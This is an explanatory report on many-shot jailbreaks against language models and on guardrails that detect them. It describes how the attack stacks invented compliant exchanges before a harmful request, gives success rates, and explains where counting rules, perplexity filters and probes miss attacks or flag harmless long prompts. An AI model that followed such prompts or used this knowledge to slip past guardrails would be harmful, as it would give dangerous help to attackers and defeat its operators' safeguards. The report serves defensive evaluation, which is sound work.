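# Detecting many-shot jailbreak prompts without blocking harmless long prompts

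## Many-shot jailbreaking and the two ways a guardrail can err

A many-shot jailbreak is a long prompt that gets a large language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another, and puts the real request at the end. The model tends to continue the pattern. Companies that run such models add guardrails, which are systems outside the model's own training that check prompts or answers and can block, alter or flag them. A guardrail against many-shot jailbreaks can let an attack through, or it can block a harmless long prompt, such as a codebase, a chat log or a set of labelled examples. Reducing one error usually increases the other, and because attacks are a tiny share of traffic, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

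### The attack and its power law

The attack needs a large context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Developers measure it in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. At the start of 2023, a typical window held around 4,000 tokens, about the length of a long essay. *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a post by the AI company Anthropic (2 April 2024), put the largest windows at a million tokens or more. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested Grok 4 Fast, a model with a claimed window of two million tokens.

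Users can fill these windows with examples. Someone might paste in 200 correctly labeled customer emails followed by one unlabeled email, and the model will label it in the same style. The model picks up the task from the prompt, without retraining. Researchers call this in-context learning, and each example is a shot. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) traces the first demonstration of in-context learning to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

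A many-shot jailbreak is a prompt containing many example exchanges, called shots, in which an assistant gives harmful help. Anthropic tested up to 256 shots in one prompt. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), which reports these tests, found that five shots had no visible effect on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time, while 256 worked consistently. The share of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On a set of yes/no questions about malevolent personality traits, around 128 shots were enough to make all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, give the malevolent answers.

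The rise follows a regular curve. For a prompt with n shots, Anil and colleagues fitted this power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n shots)] = C · n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, and E is an average over many target requests. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the minus sign makes the left side positive. The left side shrinks as the harmful answer becomes more likely. C sets the height of the curve when there are few shots. The exponent α measures how fast the model learns from the shots, with each doubling of n dividing the first term by 2^α. K is a floor that the curve approaches as n grows. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the harmful answer becomes almost certain with enough shots.

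An example with invented numbers shows why the attack can seem weak with few shots. If C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, with natural logarithms, the probability of the harmful answer is about 0.005% with one shot, 1% with five, 8% with 16 and 54% with 256. The probability rises gradually, with no threshold between five and 256 shots. A tester who samples a few dozen answers at five shots will probably see only refusals, which is why Anil and colleagues measured log-probabilities as well as counting harmful answers.

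The most important result for detection is that harmless tasks follow the same kind of power law as the attack. Anil and colleagues gave models examples from six question-answering datasets unrelated to safety, and the probability of the right answer rose with the number of shots. This suggests that the attack is ordinary in-context learning from bad examples, using the same ability that makes the customer-email prompt work. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models also learned faster in context (a larger α), so both the useful ability and the weakness increased with model size. Anil and colleagues warn that if the same circuits are responsible for both, it may be hard to protect a model from the attack without damaging the learning that users want.

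Two curves of the same shape are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because power laws appear in many kinds of learning. The paper adds a theoretical argument that two simplified mechanisms based on induction heads, components of a model that continue patterns from earlier in the text, also produce power laws. It leaves testing those mechanisms to later work. Whether or not the mechanism is shared, a detector can't identify an attack from a large number of examples or from how readily the model follows them.

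*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* found the power law again on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. But in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that attack success on Llama and Qwen models did not rise steadily with the number of shots, and that context length predicted success better.

### What is known of current models

The 2024 success rates describe models that developers have long since replaced, and Anthropic had already put mitigations in place on its own systems when it published. Evidence on newer models is mostly indirect.

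The broadest recent test comes from the safety organisation FAR.AI. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques against flagship models in June and July 2026, using requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For Grok 4.5, they found 63 through a random search and 385 among combinations that an expert chose; for Gemini 3.1 Pro, they found 18 and 231. One of the 67 techniques used invented earlier turns, but only as a short priming device, so the results are weak evidence about prompts with hundreds of shots.

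Length alone no longer seems to make most models unsafe. As a control condition, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) placed one plainly worded harmful request in a context of 64,000 tokens. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stayed safe in 95% of cases on average, compared with 100% with no added context. Gemini 3 Flash stayed safe in only 55%. This test is easier for a model than a many-shot prompt, though, because it contains no examples that push the model towards compliance.

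Researchers still treat the attack as a current problem. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody appears to have published a many-shot test of the newest flagship models, so a company that deploys one has no published results to rely on and some reason to keep a guardrail.

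### Where a guardrail can sit

A guardrail can check the prompt before the model reads it, usually with a guard model, which is a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. This check can stop an attack before the model answers, but it has to judge the prompt without knowing how the model would respond, and it has to handle the prompt's full length. *LongGuard* (2026) names many-shot jailbreaks among the long inputs that now challenge guard models trained on short text.

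A second place for a guardrail is inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Probes add little computation because the model produces these activations anyway, but many-shot prompts may make them less reliable. Chen and colleagues tracked the activations of one fixed harmful question in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as they put more harmful examples in front of it. With one example, the question's activations lay among those of harmful prompts. They moved progressively further away with two, four and eight examples, and with 16 they lay on the benign side. Chen and colleagues interpret this drift as a temporary equivalent of fine-tuning the model on the examples. Their plot reduces the activations to two dimensions, so it does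 not prove that a trained probe would fail to detect the harmful question, but it is a reason to doubt a probe that uses only the final question's activations.

An output check examines the model's answer. This is useful against many-shot attacks because the prompt may run to 70,000 tokens while the answer fills a page, and harmful instructions look much the same whatever prompt produced them. However, the check happens after the model has generated the answer, and if the service shows answers word by word, the user may already have read part of it.

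Timm and colleagues recommend combining these positions so that one layer can catch jailbreaks that another misses. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence with both an input and an output stage, and it counts the jailbreaks that the input detector misses, then measures the share of those that the output stage catches. But if any layer can block a prompt on its own, the false alarms from all the layers also add up.

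A detector's false positive rate also depends on where it runs and what kind of text it reads. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, on AI agents that act in a physical setting. Llama Guard raised false alarms on 2.68% of safe tasks at the perception stage and 18.39% at the planning stage, where it checked the agent's concrete plan. The planning rate is plausibly higher because the action verbs in a plan look riskier out of context.

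### Measuring the two errors

Most detectors give each prompt a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which the detector flags the prompt. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false negative rate is the share of attacks that it misses, or one minus recall. The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags. Lowering the threshold generally raises both recall and the false positive rate, though one of them may stay the same.

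Because the two error rates have different denominators, a single accuracy figure can hide a large difference between them. For example, the automated judge that Timm and colleagues used to score answers agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 examples, but it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks while wrongly counting 2.3% of the failed ones as successes. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) measures the two errors separately. It uses recall and the false negative rate to test jailbreak detection, and tests for false positives on benign prompts that contain harmful-looking words. Benign prompts that closely resemble attacks are called hard negatives.

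A low false positive rate doesn't prove that a detector is good either. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 benign prompts (1.83%), while two other detectors, JBShield and GradSafe, rejected one and three. The paper attributes their low rates to more permissive rules, which flagged fewer prompts of every kind.

Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by using AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. AUROC equals the probability that the detector scores a random attack above a random benign prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. *SafeDream* (2026) follows a common practice of using each guardrail's default threshold to decide what to flag and its continuous score to compute AUROC.

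AUROC can overstate how well a detector works at a very low false positive rate. Suppose that 1% of benign prompts are sets of examples that score higher than every attack, and that all other benign prompts score lower than every attack. The AUROC is 0.99, yet the operator cannot catch any attacks without also flagging that 1% of benign prompts.

### What a rare attack does to the alarms

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. An operator can use it to estimate how likely a flagged prompt is to be an attack. It depends on both the detector and the base rate, which is the share of all incoming prompts that are attacks.

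Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 long prompts, of which 100 are attacks. These numbers are illustrative, since operators rarely know the true base rate of attacks. A detector with 95% recall catches 95 attacks and misses five. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 benign prompts. In the table, recall stays at 95% and the false positive rate varies.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
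|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate is wrong in more than 99 of every 100 alarms. When attacks are this rare, about half the alarms are right if the false positive rate equals recall times the base rate, which here is 0.95 × 0.0001, or just under 0.01%. If attacks were ten times rarer, the false positive rate would also have to be ten times lower to keep half the alarms right.

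Most published false positive rates are well above that level. On one benign dataset, *GuardrailAgent* reports false positive rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. If each had 95% recall at the base rate above, about one alarm in 12 would be correct for Llama Guard 4 and one in 230 for OpenAI's service. These false positive rates may not hold on long prompts.

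Small test sets cannot measure very low false-alarm rates precisely. *HE-Guardrail* counted one false alarm for JBShield among 1,805 prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.001% to 0.3% for the true rate. To show with the same confidence that a rate is below 0.01%, a tester needs roughly 30,000 benign prompts without a false alarm, and they should resemble the prompts that the service receives.

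How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the operator responds to it. If a flag only triggers a second automated check, 9,999 false alarms may be tolerable. If a flag blocks the prompt, the operator refuses 9,999 harmless requests to stop 95 attacks. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that content filters catch many published jailbreaks, and argues that once recall is high, developers should focus on lowering false positives. Many of the errors it found came from words such as "bomb" in historical or medical discussions, and a year of chat logs is far more likely to contain such words than a one-line question.

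## Early defences that retrain the model or change the prompt

A developer can respond to the attack without blocking anyone, either by training the model to resist it or by changing each prompt before the model reads it. Anthropic tried both in 2024. In the best-known result from that work, placing a fixed warning around every prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Some accounts wrongly attribute this result to a classifier.

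### Shorter windows and more training

The surest defence is to shorten the context window so that a prompt can hold only a few examples, too few for the attack to work. Anil and colleagues preferred not to take long inputs away from users. The window would also have to be very short. In their tests, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to at most 1.2% of requests in any of four categories of misuse when the prompt contained eight shots. The rates rose to between 4% and 18% with 32 shots, and to between 39% and 73% with 205. The longest prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens, or roughly 300 tokens per shot, so a window limited to eight shots would hold about 2,500 tokens, less than users had at the start of 2023.

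Fine-tuning the model to refuse leaves the window alone. Anil and colleagues judged it by what it did to the attack's power law, which with K at zero is a straight line on logarithmic axes:

log(−E[log P]) = log C − α · log n

A higher intercept, log C, makes the harmful answer less likely at every prompt length, while a smaller slope, α, makes each added example count for less. If the attack works once −E[log P] has fallen to some level L, the number of shots it needs is

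n = (C / L)^(1/α)

In the earlier example with C = 10 and α = 0.5, the harmful answer reached a probability of 54% at 256 shots. Doubling C raises the number of shots needed to reach that probability to 1,024, while halving α raises it to 65,536. Reducing α is therefore a far more effective defence against long prompts than increasing C, but training failed to change α.

Anil and colleagues first measured how the power law changed during ordinary safety training, which combined supervised fine-tuning (the model imitates good answers) with reinforcement learning (a reward signal favours good answers). They then used both methods to train on the attack itself. In the supervised version, they trained the model to always give a harmless final answer to prompts with one to ten shots, in every mixture of harmful and harmless examples, and tested it on up to 30 shots. In the reinforcement learning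 version, they gave a smaller Claude model attack prompts of up to ten shots, and a second model penalised its harmful answers. Both kinds of training raised the intercept, so the model became safer when the prompt held no examples. Each further example still raised the probability of a harmful answer about as fast as before, and the company wrote in its blog post that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

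Delaying the attack may be enough to protect a model with a short context window, because each fixed rise in log C multiplies the number of shots the attack needs. Anil and colleagues doubted that this protection would last, since combining the examples with other jailbreaks can lower log C again. They wanted a defence that reduces α or raises K, because a positive K limits the probability of a harmful answer however long the prompt becomes. But training did not noticeably change K either. They left open whether a different kind of fine-tuning might work.

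### What produced the fall from 61% to 2%

In the blog post, Anil and colleagues reported more success with methods that involve "classification and modification of the prompt" before the model reads it. They wrote that one such technique cut attack success from 61% to 2% in one case. Readers could easily assume that a classifier alone produced this result, and The Decoder's *Anthropic study reveals how malicious examples can bypass LLM safety measures* credits it to a technique that "classifies and modifies the prompt".

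The full paper attributes the figure to the Cautionary Warning Defense, which adds a paragraph before the prompt and a one-sentence reminder after it. In the paragraph, the researchers warned Claude 2.0 that the question might be a trick, but might also be harmless, and that it was free to refuse. They added the same text to every test prompt. The only classifier in the experiment scored the model's answers.

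Anil and colleagues ran the test on 256 harmful questions, each preceded by 8 to 205 shots. They compared the warning with an In-Context Defense, which starts the prompt with 20 examples of Claude 2.0 refusing other harmful questions. At 205 shots, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with no defence, 54% with the refusals and 2% with the warning. More than 20 refusals might work better against 205 examples of compliance, but Anil and colleagues considered it impractical to adjust a defence to the size of each attack.

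According to the paper's main text, these questions came from the deception category, but according to its appendix, they covered all the misuse categories. The appendix is probably right, because in the paper's other results, undefended 205-shot attacks succeeded 73% of the time on deception and 59% on average across the four categories, and 59% is much closer to 61%.

The effect is far too large to be chance, but the remaining 2% success rate is only about five answers out of 256. The classifier that scored the answers was about 98% accurate on hand-labelled examples, so its errors could be as large as the success rate it was measuring. Anil and colleagues did not report how the warning changed the intercept and slope. Attack success stayed low at every length up to 205 shots, but that doesn't rule out a delay like the one fine-tuning caused.

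Neither the post nor the paper reports a false positive rate. The warning doesn't flag anything, so the equivalent error is a harmless prompt that the model refuses, or answers worse, because of the warning. Anil and colleagues left measuring that effect to future work. The post's wording suggests Anthropic may have used a classifier to choose which live prompts to change, but the post doesn't report recall for one. The trained classifiers in Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* are a later, separate system.

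### Stripping role tags from the prompt

A chat model receives a conversation as one stream of text, in which role tags mark where each user or assistant turn begins. In training, the text under the assistant's tag is mostly the model's own well-behaved output, so an attacker who types these tags into a prompt may make invented answers look like the model's own. Input sanitization removes the user and assistant tags from the user's input but leaves the text of the invented exchanges, including the harmful parts.

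In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery tested sanitization and fine-tuning, separately and together, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To simulate the effect of sanitization, they built test prompts with randomly generated labels, assuming that an attacker who can't use the real tags will write other labels instead.

The fine-tuning used about 4,000 training examples. Some were attack prompts with 8 to 65 shots that ended with the assistant refusing, or answering politely where the shots had been insulting. Half of these prompts used the real tags and half used substitute labels. The rest of the training set was ordinary conversations, to preserve the model's chat abilities, and number-sequence puzzles, to preserve its ability to learn from examples.

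Ackerman and Panickssery then tested 100 target questions from each of four datasets. Two language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, judged whether each answer was appropriate. The table shows the share of inappropriate answers, averaged over the two judges, when the prompt contained 48 shots (28 for the third dataset).

| Dataset | No defence | Tags stripped | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
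| Harmful questions, set 1 | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Stripping the tags was enough for the harmful questions. It did much less against the insult prompts, in which the questions are harmless and the examples show an assistant answering them with abuse. The model may have kept following the examples because those prompts contain no harmful request to refuse. Fine-tuning worked on all four sets. The small differences between fine-tuning alone and both defences together are within the noise of 100 questions, but on three of the four sets the model gave the inappropriate answer a significantly lower probability with both defences than with either alone.

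Fine-tuning also flattened the slope, which contradicts the 2024 result. On three datasets, the inappropriate answer no longer became more likely as the number of shots rose. On the first set of harmful questions it still did, though more slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to the substitute labels in their training data, and report that a model fine-tuned without them did not generalise beyond its training set.

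Prompt length may also explain part of the disagreement. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten shots and tested on up to 30, so they measured how well the defence extended to longer attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks at least as long as any in their tests, and a flat slope within the trained range is weak evidence about attacks with hundreds of shots. For the first set of harmful questions, they project that the fine-tuned model would start to fail at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. That is about four times the 8,192-token window they give for the model, but a small part of a million-token window.

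Stripping tags may also work less well on larger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model resisted some attacks because it couldn't make sense of the unfamiliar labels. Anil and colleagues found on Claude 2.0 that changing the labels moved the intercept without much changing the slope. They also saw in the model's internal activations that it came to treat unrelated labels much like the real ones over the first few exchanges.

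Ackerman and Panickssery also tried to mark the user's text inside the model by adding a vector to its activations. Every version was either too weak to stop the attack or strong enough to disrupt ordinary in-context learning. They had more success when they also trained the model to predict the invented assistant's later answers, which flattened the slope very well. They abandoned the method because the model might have been learning the harmful behaviour itself.

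### Effects on ordinary use

The fine-tuned model kept its ability to learn from examples, at least on a simple task. Ackerman and Panickssery gave it between 1 and 64 examples, each a string of ones and zeros followed by the matching string of "odd" and "even", with no instructions. It did about as well as the original model. On MT-Bench, a standard test of two-turn conversation scored out of ten, the original model got 7.85 and the fine-tuned one 7.73, a difference well within the noise. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer of 200 harmless questions that look harmful than the original did.

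The results for long conversations were less reassuring. After long harmless chats from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 Turbo judged 78% of the original model's replies appropriate and 69% of the fine-tuned model's. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 21 percentage points to a gain of three. When the judges compared the replies side by side, they preferred the original model's in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in about 20%. The fine-tuned model had lost some of the original's explanatory style and its tendency to use lists.

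All these checks compare the fine-tuned model with the original. They don't measure how stripping role tags affects harmless prompts that contain them, such as saved chat logs or datasets of conversations. The example-learning task also stopped at 64 short examples, far fewer than some users paste in. An operator would need to test both cases before relying on either defence.

### Blocking a prompt or altering it

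An operator can tolerate more false alarms from a detector that triggers a change to the prompt than from one that triggers a refusal, because a user whose harmless prompt is changed may still get a usable answer.

The earlier example had 100 attacks among 1,000,000 long prompts, and a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Here we also assume that attacks succeed 61% of the time without a warning and 2% with one, as on Claude 2.0, and that the warning spoils the answers to 2% of harmless prompts. The last figure is invented, since Anil and colleagues did not measure it.

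| Response | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused or spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Block flagged prompts | 3 | 9,999 |
| Add a warning to flagged prompts | 5 | about 200 |
| Add a warning to every prompt | 2 | about 20,000 |

Adding the warning only to flagged prompts spares about 9,800 users and lets through about two more attacks. That looks worthwhile for most requests, but it may not be where a single successful attack could do great harm, such as a request for help with a weapon.

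Adding the warning to every prompt stops the most attacks but spoils the most answers, because even a low rate adds up over a million prompts. On these numbers, harmless users would be better off with the warning than with blocking only if it spoiled less than the detector's false positive rate of 1% of their answers. The 2024 result doesn't include the rate of spoiled answers, so it doesn't show whether the warning meets this condition.

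Altering a prompt also has a drawback not shown in the table. A user who gets a refusal knows something went wrong and can rephrase or complain, but a silent change is harder to notice. For example, someone might paste in a year of chat logs and ask how often the assistant apologised. If the service has removed the tags that show who wrote what, the model may return a plausible but wrong count.

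## Detecting repeated exchanges by their form

A many-shot jailbreak repeats the same speaker labels dozens or hundreds of times, and a detector can count them without analyzing the text's meaning. Counting labels requires only a text search, which uses far less compute than running a guard model over 70,000 tokens. But many harmless long prompts also repeat speaker labels in this way.

### A rule that counts exchanges

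*I Caught a Jailbreak Attack That Hides Inside Normal Conversations* (2026), by the developer Ayush Singh, describes how he built such a detector. It is one layer of Failure Intelligence Engine, an open-source guardrail that he maintains alone, and all the figures for it come from him.

Singh's first version flagged every prompt with at least four pairs of "Human" and "Assistant" labels. He ran it on 20 harmless educational prompts and it flagged 30% of them, or six. His example of a false alarm is a chemistry teacher who asks four questions in a row. He then changed the rule to this:

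| Pairs of labels in the prompt | Decision |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | Pass |
| 4 to 7 | Flag if any exchange contains a word from a list of harmful terms |
| 8 or more | Flag |

The new version flagged none of the 20 harmless prompts, and the complete guardrail caught all 30 attack prompts in his test. According to Failure Intelligence Engine's documentation, the counting rule alone caught 17 of the 30 attacks (57%), and other layers, such as a search for known jailbreak phrases, caught the rest.

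If the full detector follows the simplified code in Singh's post, it flags every prompt with eight or more pairs. The 20 harmless test prompts and the 13 attacks that the rule missed must then have had fewer than eight pairs each. With so few examples, the attack barely worked even on Claude 2.0. The rule would also flag every harmless prompt with eight or more pairs that use these labels, a false positive rate of 100%, but Singh's test could not show this because it included no such prompts.

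Singh set the cut-off at eight because, he writes, that many examples condition the model whatever their topic. Anil and colleagues, whose paper Singh credits to Google DeepMind instead of Anthropic, found a smooth curve with no such point. Singh also describes a different attack from theirs, in which harmless exchanges lead up to one harmful request. This helps to explain his rule, because a detector can't recognize harmless exchanges as an attack by their content and can only count them.

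The word list is also a problem because its eight entries include "synthesize" and "exploit", which are ordinary words in chemistry and software. A chemistry teacher who asks five questions, one of them about how to synthesize aspirin, would still trigger the detector.

### What zero false alarms can prove

A detector that makes no errors on a small test may still make many in use. Suppose its true false positive rate is p, and a tester tries it on n harmless prompts picked at random from those that users send. The probability of seeing no false alarm is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

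(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the rounded value of −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Harmless prompts tested, none flagged | Upper bound on the false positive rate | False alarms it allows per million harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | about 139,000 |
| 100 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
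| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 100 |

Singh's 20 clean prompts are therefore compatible with a detector that flags one harmless prompt in seven. Even with 300 clean prompts, the false-positive rate could still be 1%, and at that rate almost every alarm in the earlier base-rate example was false. The same arithmetic applies to recall, so a detector that catches 30 out of 30 test attacks could still miss almost one in ten.

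The bound also assumes that the developer did not use the test prompts to build the detector. Singh changed his rule after seeing it fail on 20 prompts and then, it seems, tested the new rule on the same 20. A rule that fits those prompts may do worse on others, so even 14% could be too optimistic.

Singh did something similar with another part of the guardrail. Version 1.4.1 flagged 79 of 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test set. He retrained a classifier with those 79 prompts as hard negatives, and the next version flagged 12 of the 100. Some of that improvement may be real, but the classifier had been trained on most of the test prompts.

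Singh later published much worse false positive rates. On a newer page for Failure Intelligence Engine, he reports that the guardrail flags 53.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 90.4% of those in OR-Bench-hard, two collections of safe prompts written to look harmful. He adds that his earlier figure of 9%, from naturally occurring prompts, understated the problem roughly eightfold. These results show how much a false positive rate depends on which harmless prompts the developer chooses, but they don't measure the counting rule, because they describe the whole guardrail on short prompts.

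### Harmless prompts with the same form

For a detector that counts exchanges, the most important harmless prompts are those with many worked examples. *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples* (2023) already tested up to 2,000 examples in one prompt. Small models of that time gained little from large numbers of examples. OPT-350M, for instance, did best with eight or fewer on nine of ten datasets.

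Later models made better use of large numbers of examples. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) tested a version of Llama 2 adapted to contexts of up to 80,000 tokens. Its performance kept rising with far more examples than the original model could hold, and the paper describes prompting with many examples as a strong alternative to fine-tuning. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, found that extra examples helped with classification and summarisation but had no clear effect on translation and reasoning. On tasks that only require finding the most similar examples, the best of their 12 models did well up to 64,000 tokens, which is close to the length of the longest attacks that Anil and colleagues tested.

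False alarms on these prompts are likely to come in clusters. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* found that when a prompt contains many examples, their order matters less and choosing new ones for each question helps less. A developer can therefore write one set of examples, have the model process it once, and reuse it for every request. If a detector flags that set, it blocks every request from the application. An operator might see a low false positive rate across all traffic while one customer's product doesn't work at all.

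A pasted chat log resembles the attack even more closely in form. Someone who wants a summary of a long conversation with an AI system may paste in hundreds of exchanges, with the same labels that a counting rule tallies. A set of labelled customer emails might not trigger such a rule if its labels are "Email" and "Category". Whether the rule blocks a harmless user can therefore depend on how that user formats the text.

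Adding a check for harmful words does not help distinguish moderation prompts from attacks. A forum operator might paste in 200 posts, many of them threats or instructions for a crime, each followed by a label such as "remove" or "allow", and ask the model to label the next one. This prompt has the repeated structure, length and harmful words of an attack, but its answers are labels rather than harmful help. Singh's published code searches for harmful words only in the text between a "Human" label and the next "Assistant" label, so it ignores the answers.

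Test sets seldom include prompts like these. Singh's 20 prompts consisted of questions with worked answers, code examples and translations. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that naturally occurring safe conversations rarely resemble jailbreaks in structure. Its benchmark therefore adds hard negatives, which are artificial safe conversations that grow more complex, change topic and run long. An operator needs to test on ordinary traffic to estimate how many false alarms there will be, and on hard negatives to find out which users will get them.

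### Perplexity, and why length once helped

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of t tokens, x₁ to x_t, it is

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If the model predicts every token with certainty, the perplexity is 1. A perplexity of 1,000 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to guess as a random pick from 1,000 equally likely options. Fluent English scores low and strings of random symbols score high.

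This made perplexity a natural defence against a 2023 attack in which a program searches for a string of odd characters to add to a harmful request so that a model complies. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 such prompts and scored them with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These harmless prompts were often single words or short phrases, and many contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

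Alon and Kamfonas reduced these false alarms by adding token count as a feature. The attacks were fairly long, because each consisted of a full request plus the odd string, while many of the harmless prompts with extreme perplexity were very short. A classifier that used both features could flag long prompts with high perplexity without flagging the short ones.

They compared detectors by their F2 score, 5PR / (4P + R), which combines precision P and recall R and gives recall more weight. The last column excludes a small set of human-written jailbreaks.

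| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, machine-generated attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The F2 scores and the published counts of detected attacks allow a rough estimate of the false alarms. Among about 26,000 harmless test prompts, the threshold of 1,000 must have flagged between 20 and 90, while the classifier with length as a single extra input flagged only about one.

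Detecting attacks by their perplexity and length doesn't work for many-shot jailbreaks. The classifier that used both caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set but none of the 23 human-written ones, which had perplexity like that of ordinary text. A many-shot prompt also consists of ordinary sentences, and its repetition probably lowers the perplexity further, since a model soon learns to predict the labels and the style of the answers. Length doesn't separate the attack from the harmless prompts that matter here, because those are long too.

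Newer tests confirm that perplexity misses fluent attacks. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran a perplexity filter at five thresholds on 100 natural-language jailbreak prompts, such as role-plays and hypothetical scenarios, for six target models. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records. Because the records reuse the same 100 prompts, the rule of three gives an upper bound on recall of about 3%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 separate prompts would give. The prompts were not many-shot jailbreaks, although *Breaking the Assumptions* mentions that attack as one in which every message can be fluent.

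Perplexity filters can also cause false alarms on harmless long prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against attacks made of unreadable text but poorly against readable ones. Code, web addresses and mathematics may also have high perplexity, according to the paper. An operator who used such a filter against many-shot jailbreaks could block codebases and miss the attacks.

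### How much of the signal is length

If the attacks in a test are longer or shorter than the harmless prompts, a detector can do well by measuring length alone. Length is then a confounder, and any feature that grows with length will seem to detect attacks.

In *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) measured how large this effect can be in conversations where an attacker and a model take turns. The attacker, itself a language model, used a method called Crescendo, in which each message pushes a little further towards a forbidden request. It made 7,525 attempts against four models, with a limit of eight turns, and 69.6% succeeded. These figures don't apply directly to a single prompt full of invented exchanges.

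Ozmen and Majumdar converted each message into a long list of numbers, so that a conversation traced a path through a mathematical space. They computed features of the path, such as its length, the distance between its ends and how often it looped back. Simple classifiers used these features to separate successful attacks from failed ones. The data contained no harmless conversations, so it can't be used to estimate the false positive rate for ordinary users.

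In the first experiment, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991. The score was nearly perfect because every failed attack ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 turns on average. Removing the number of turns from the features made almost no difference, because the length of the path also grows with every turn.

The second experiment removed this advantage. Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the conversations with at least six turns and cut each one to six. That left 2,926 conversations, of which 21.9% were successful attacks. AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the classifier and how they encoded the messages. About 30% of the alarms were correct, compared with 21.9% for random flagging. No type of feature was reliably useful across all four combinations of classifier and encoding.

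They also estimated how much of the original signal was length. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, AUROC corresponds to a distance d′ between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

The distance d′ equals √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 gives d′ = 3.35, and 0.700 gives d′ = 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, their squared distances add, so length contributes √(3.35² − 0.74²) = 3.27. Its share of the total squared distance is (3.27 / 3.35)², or 95.1%.

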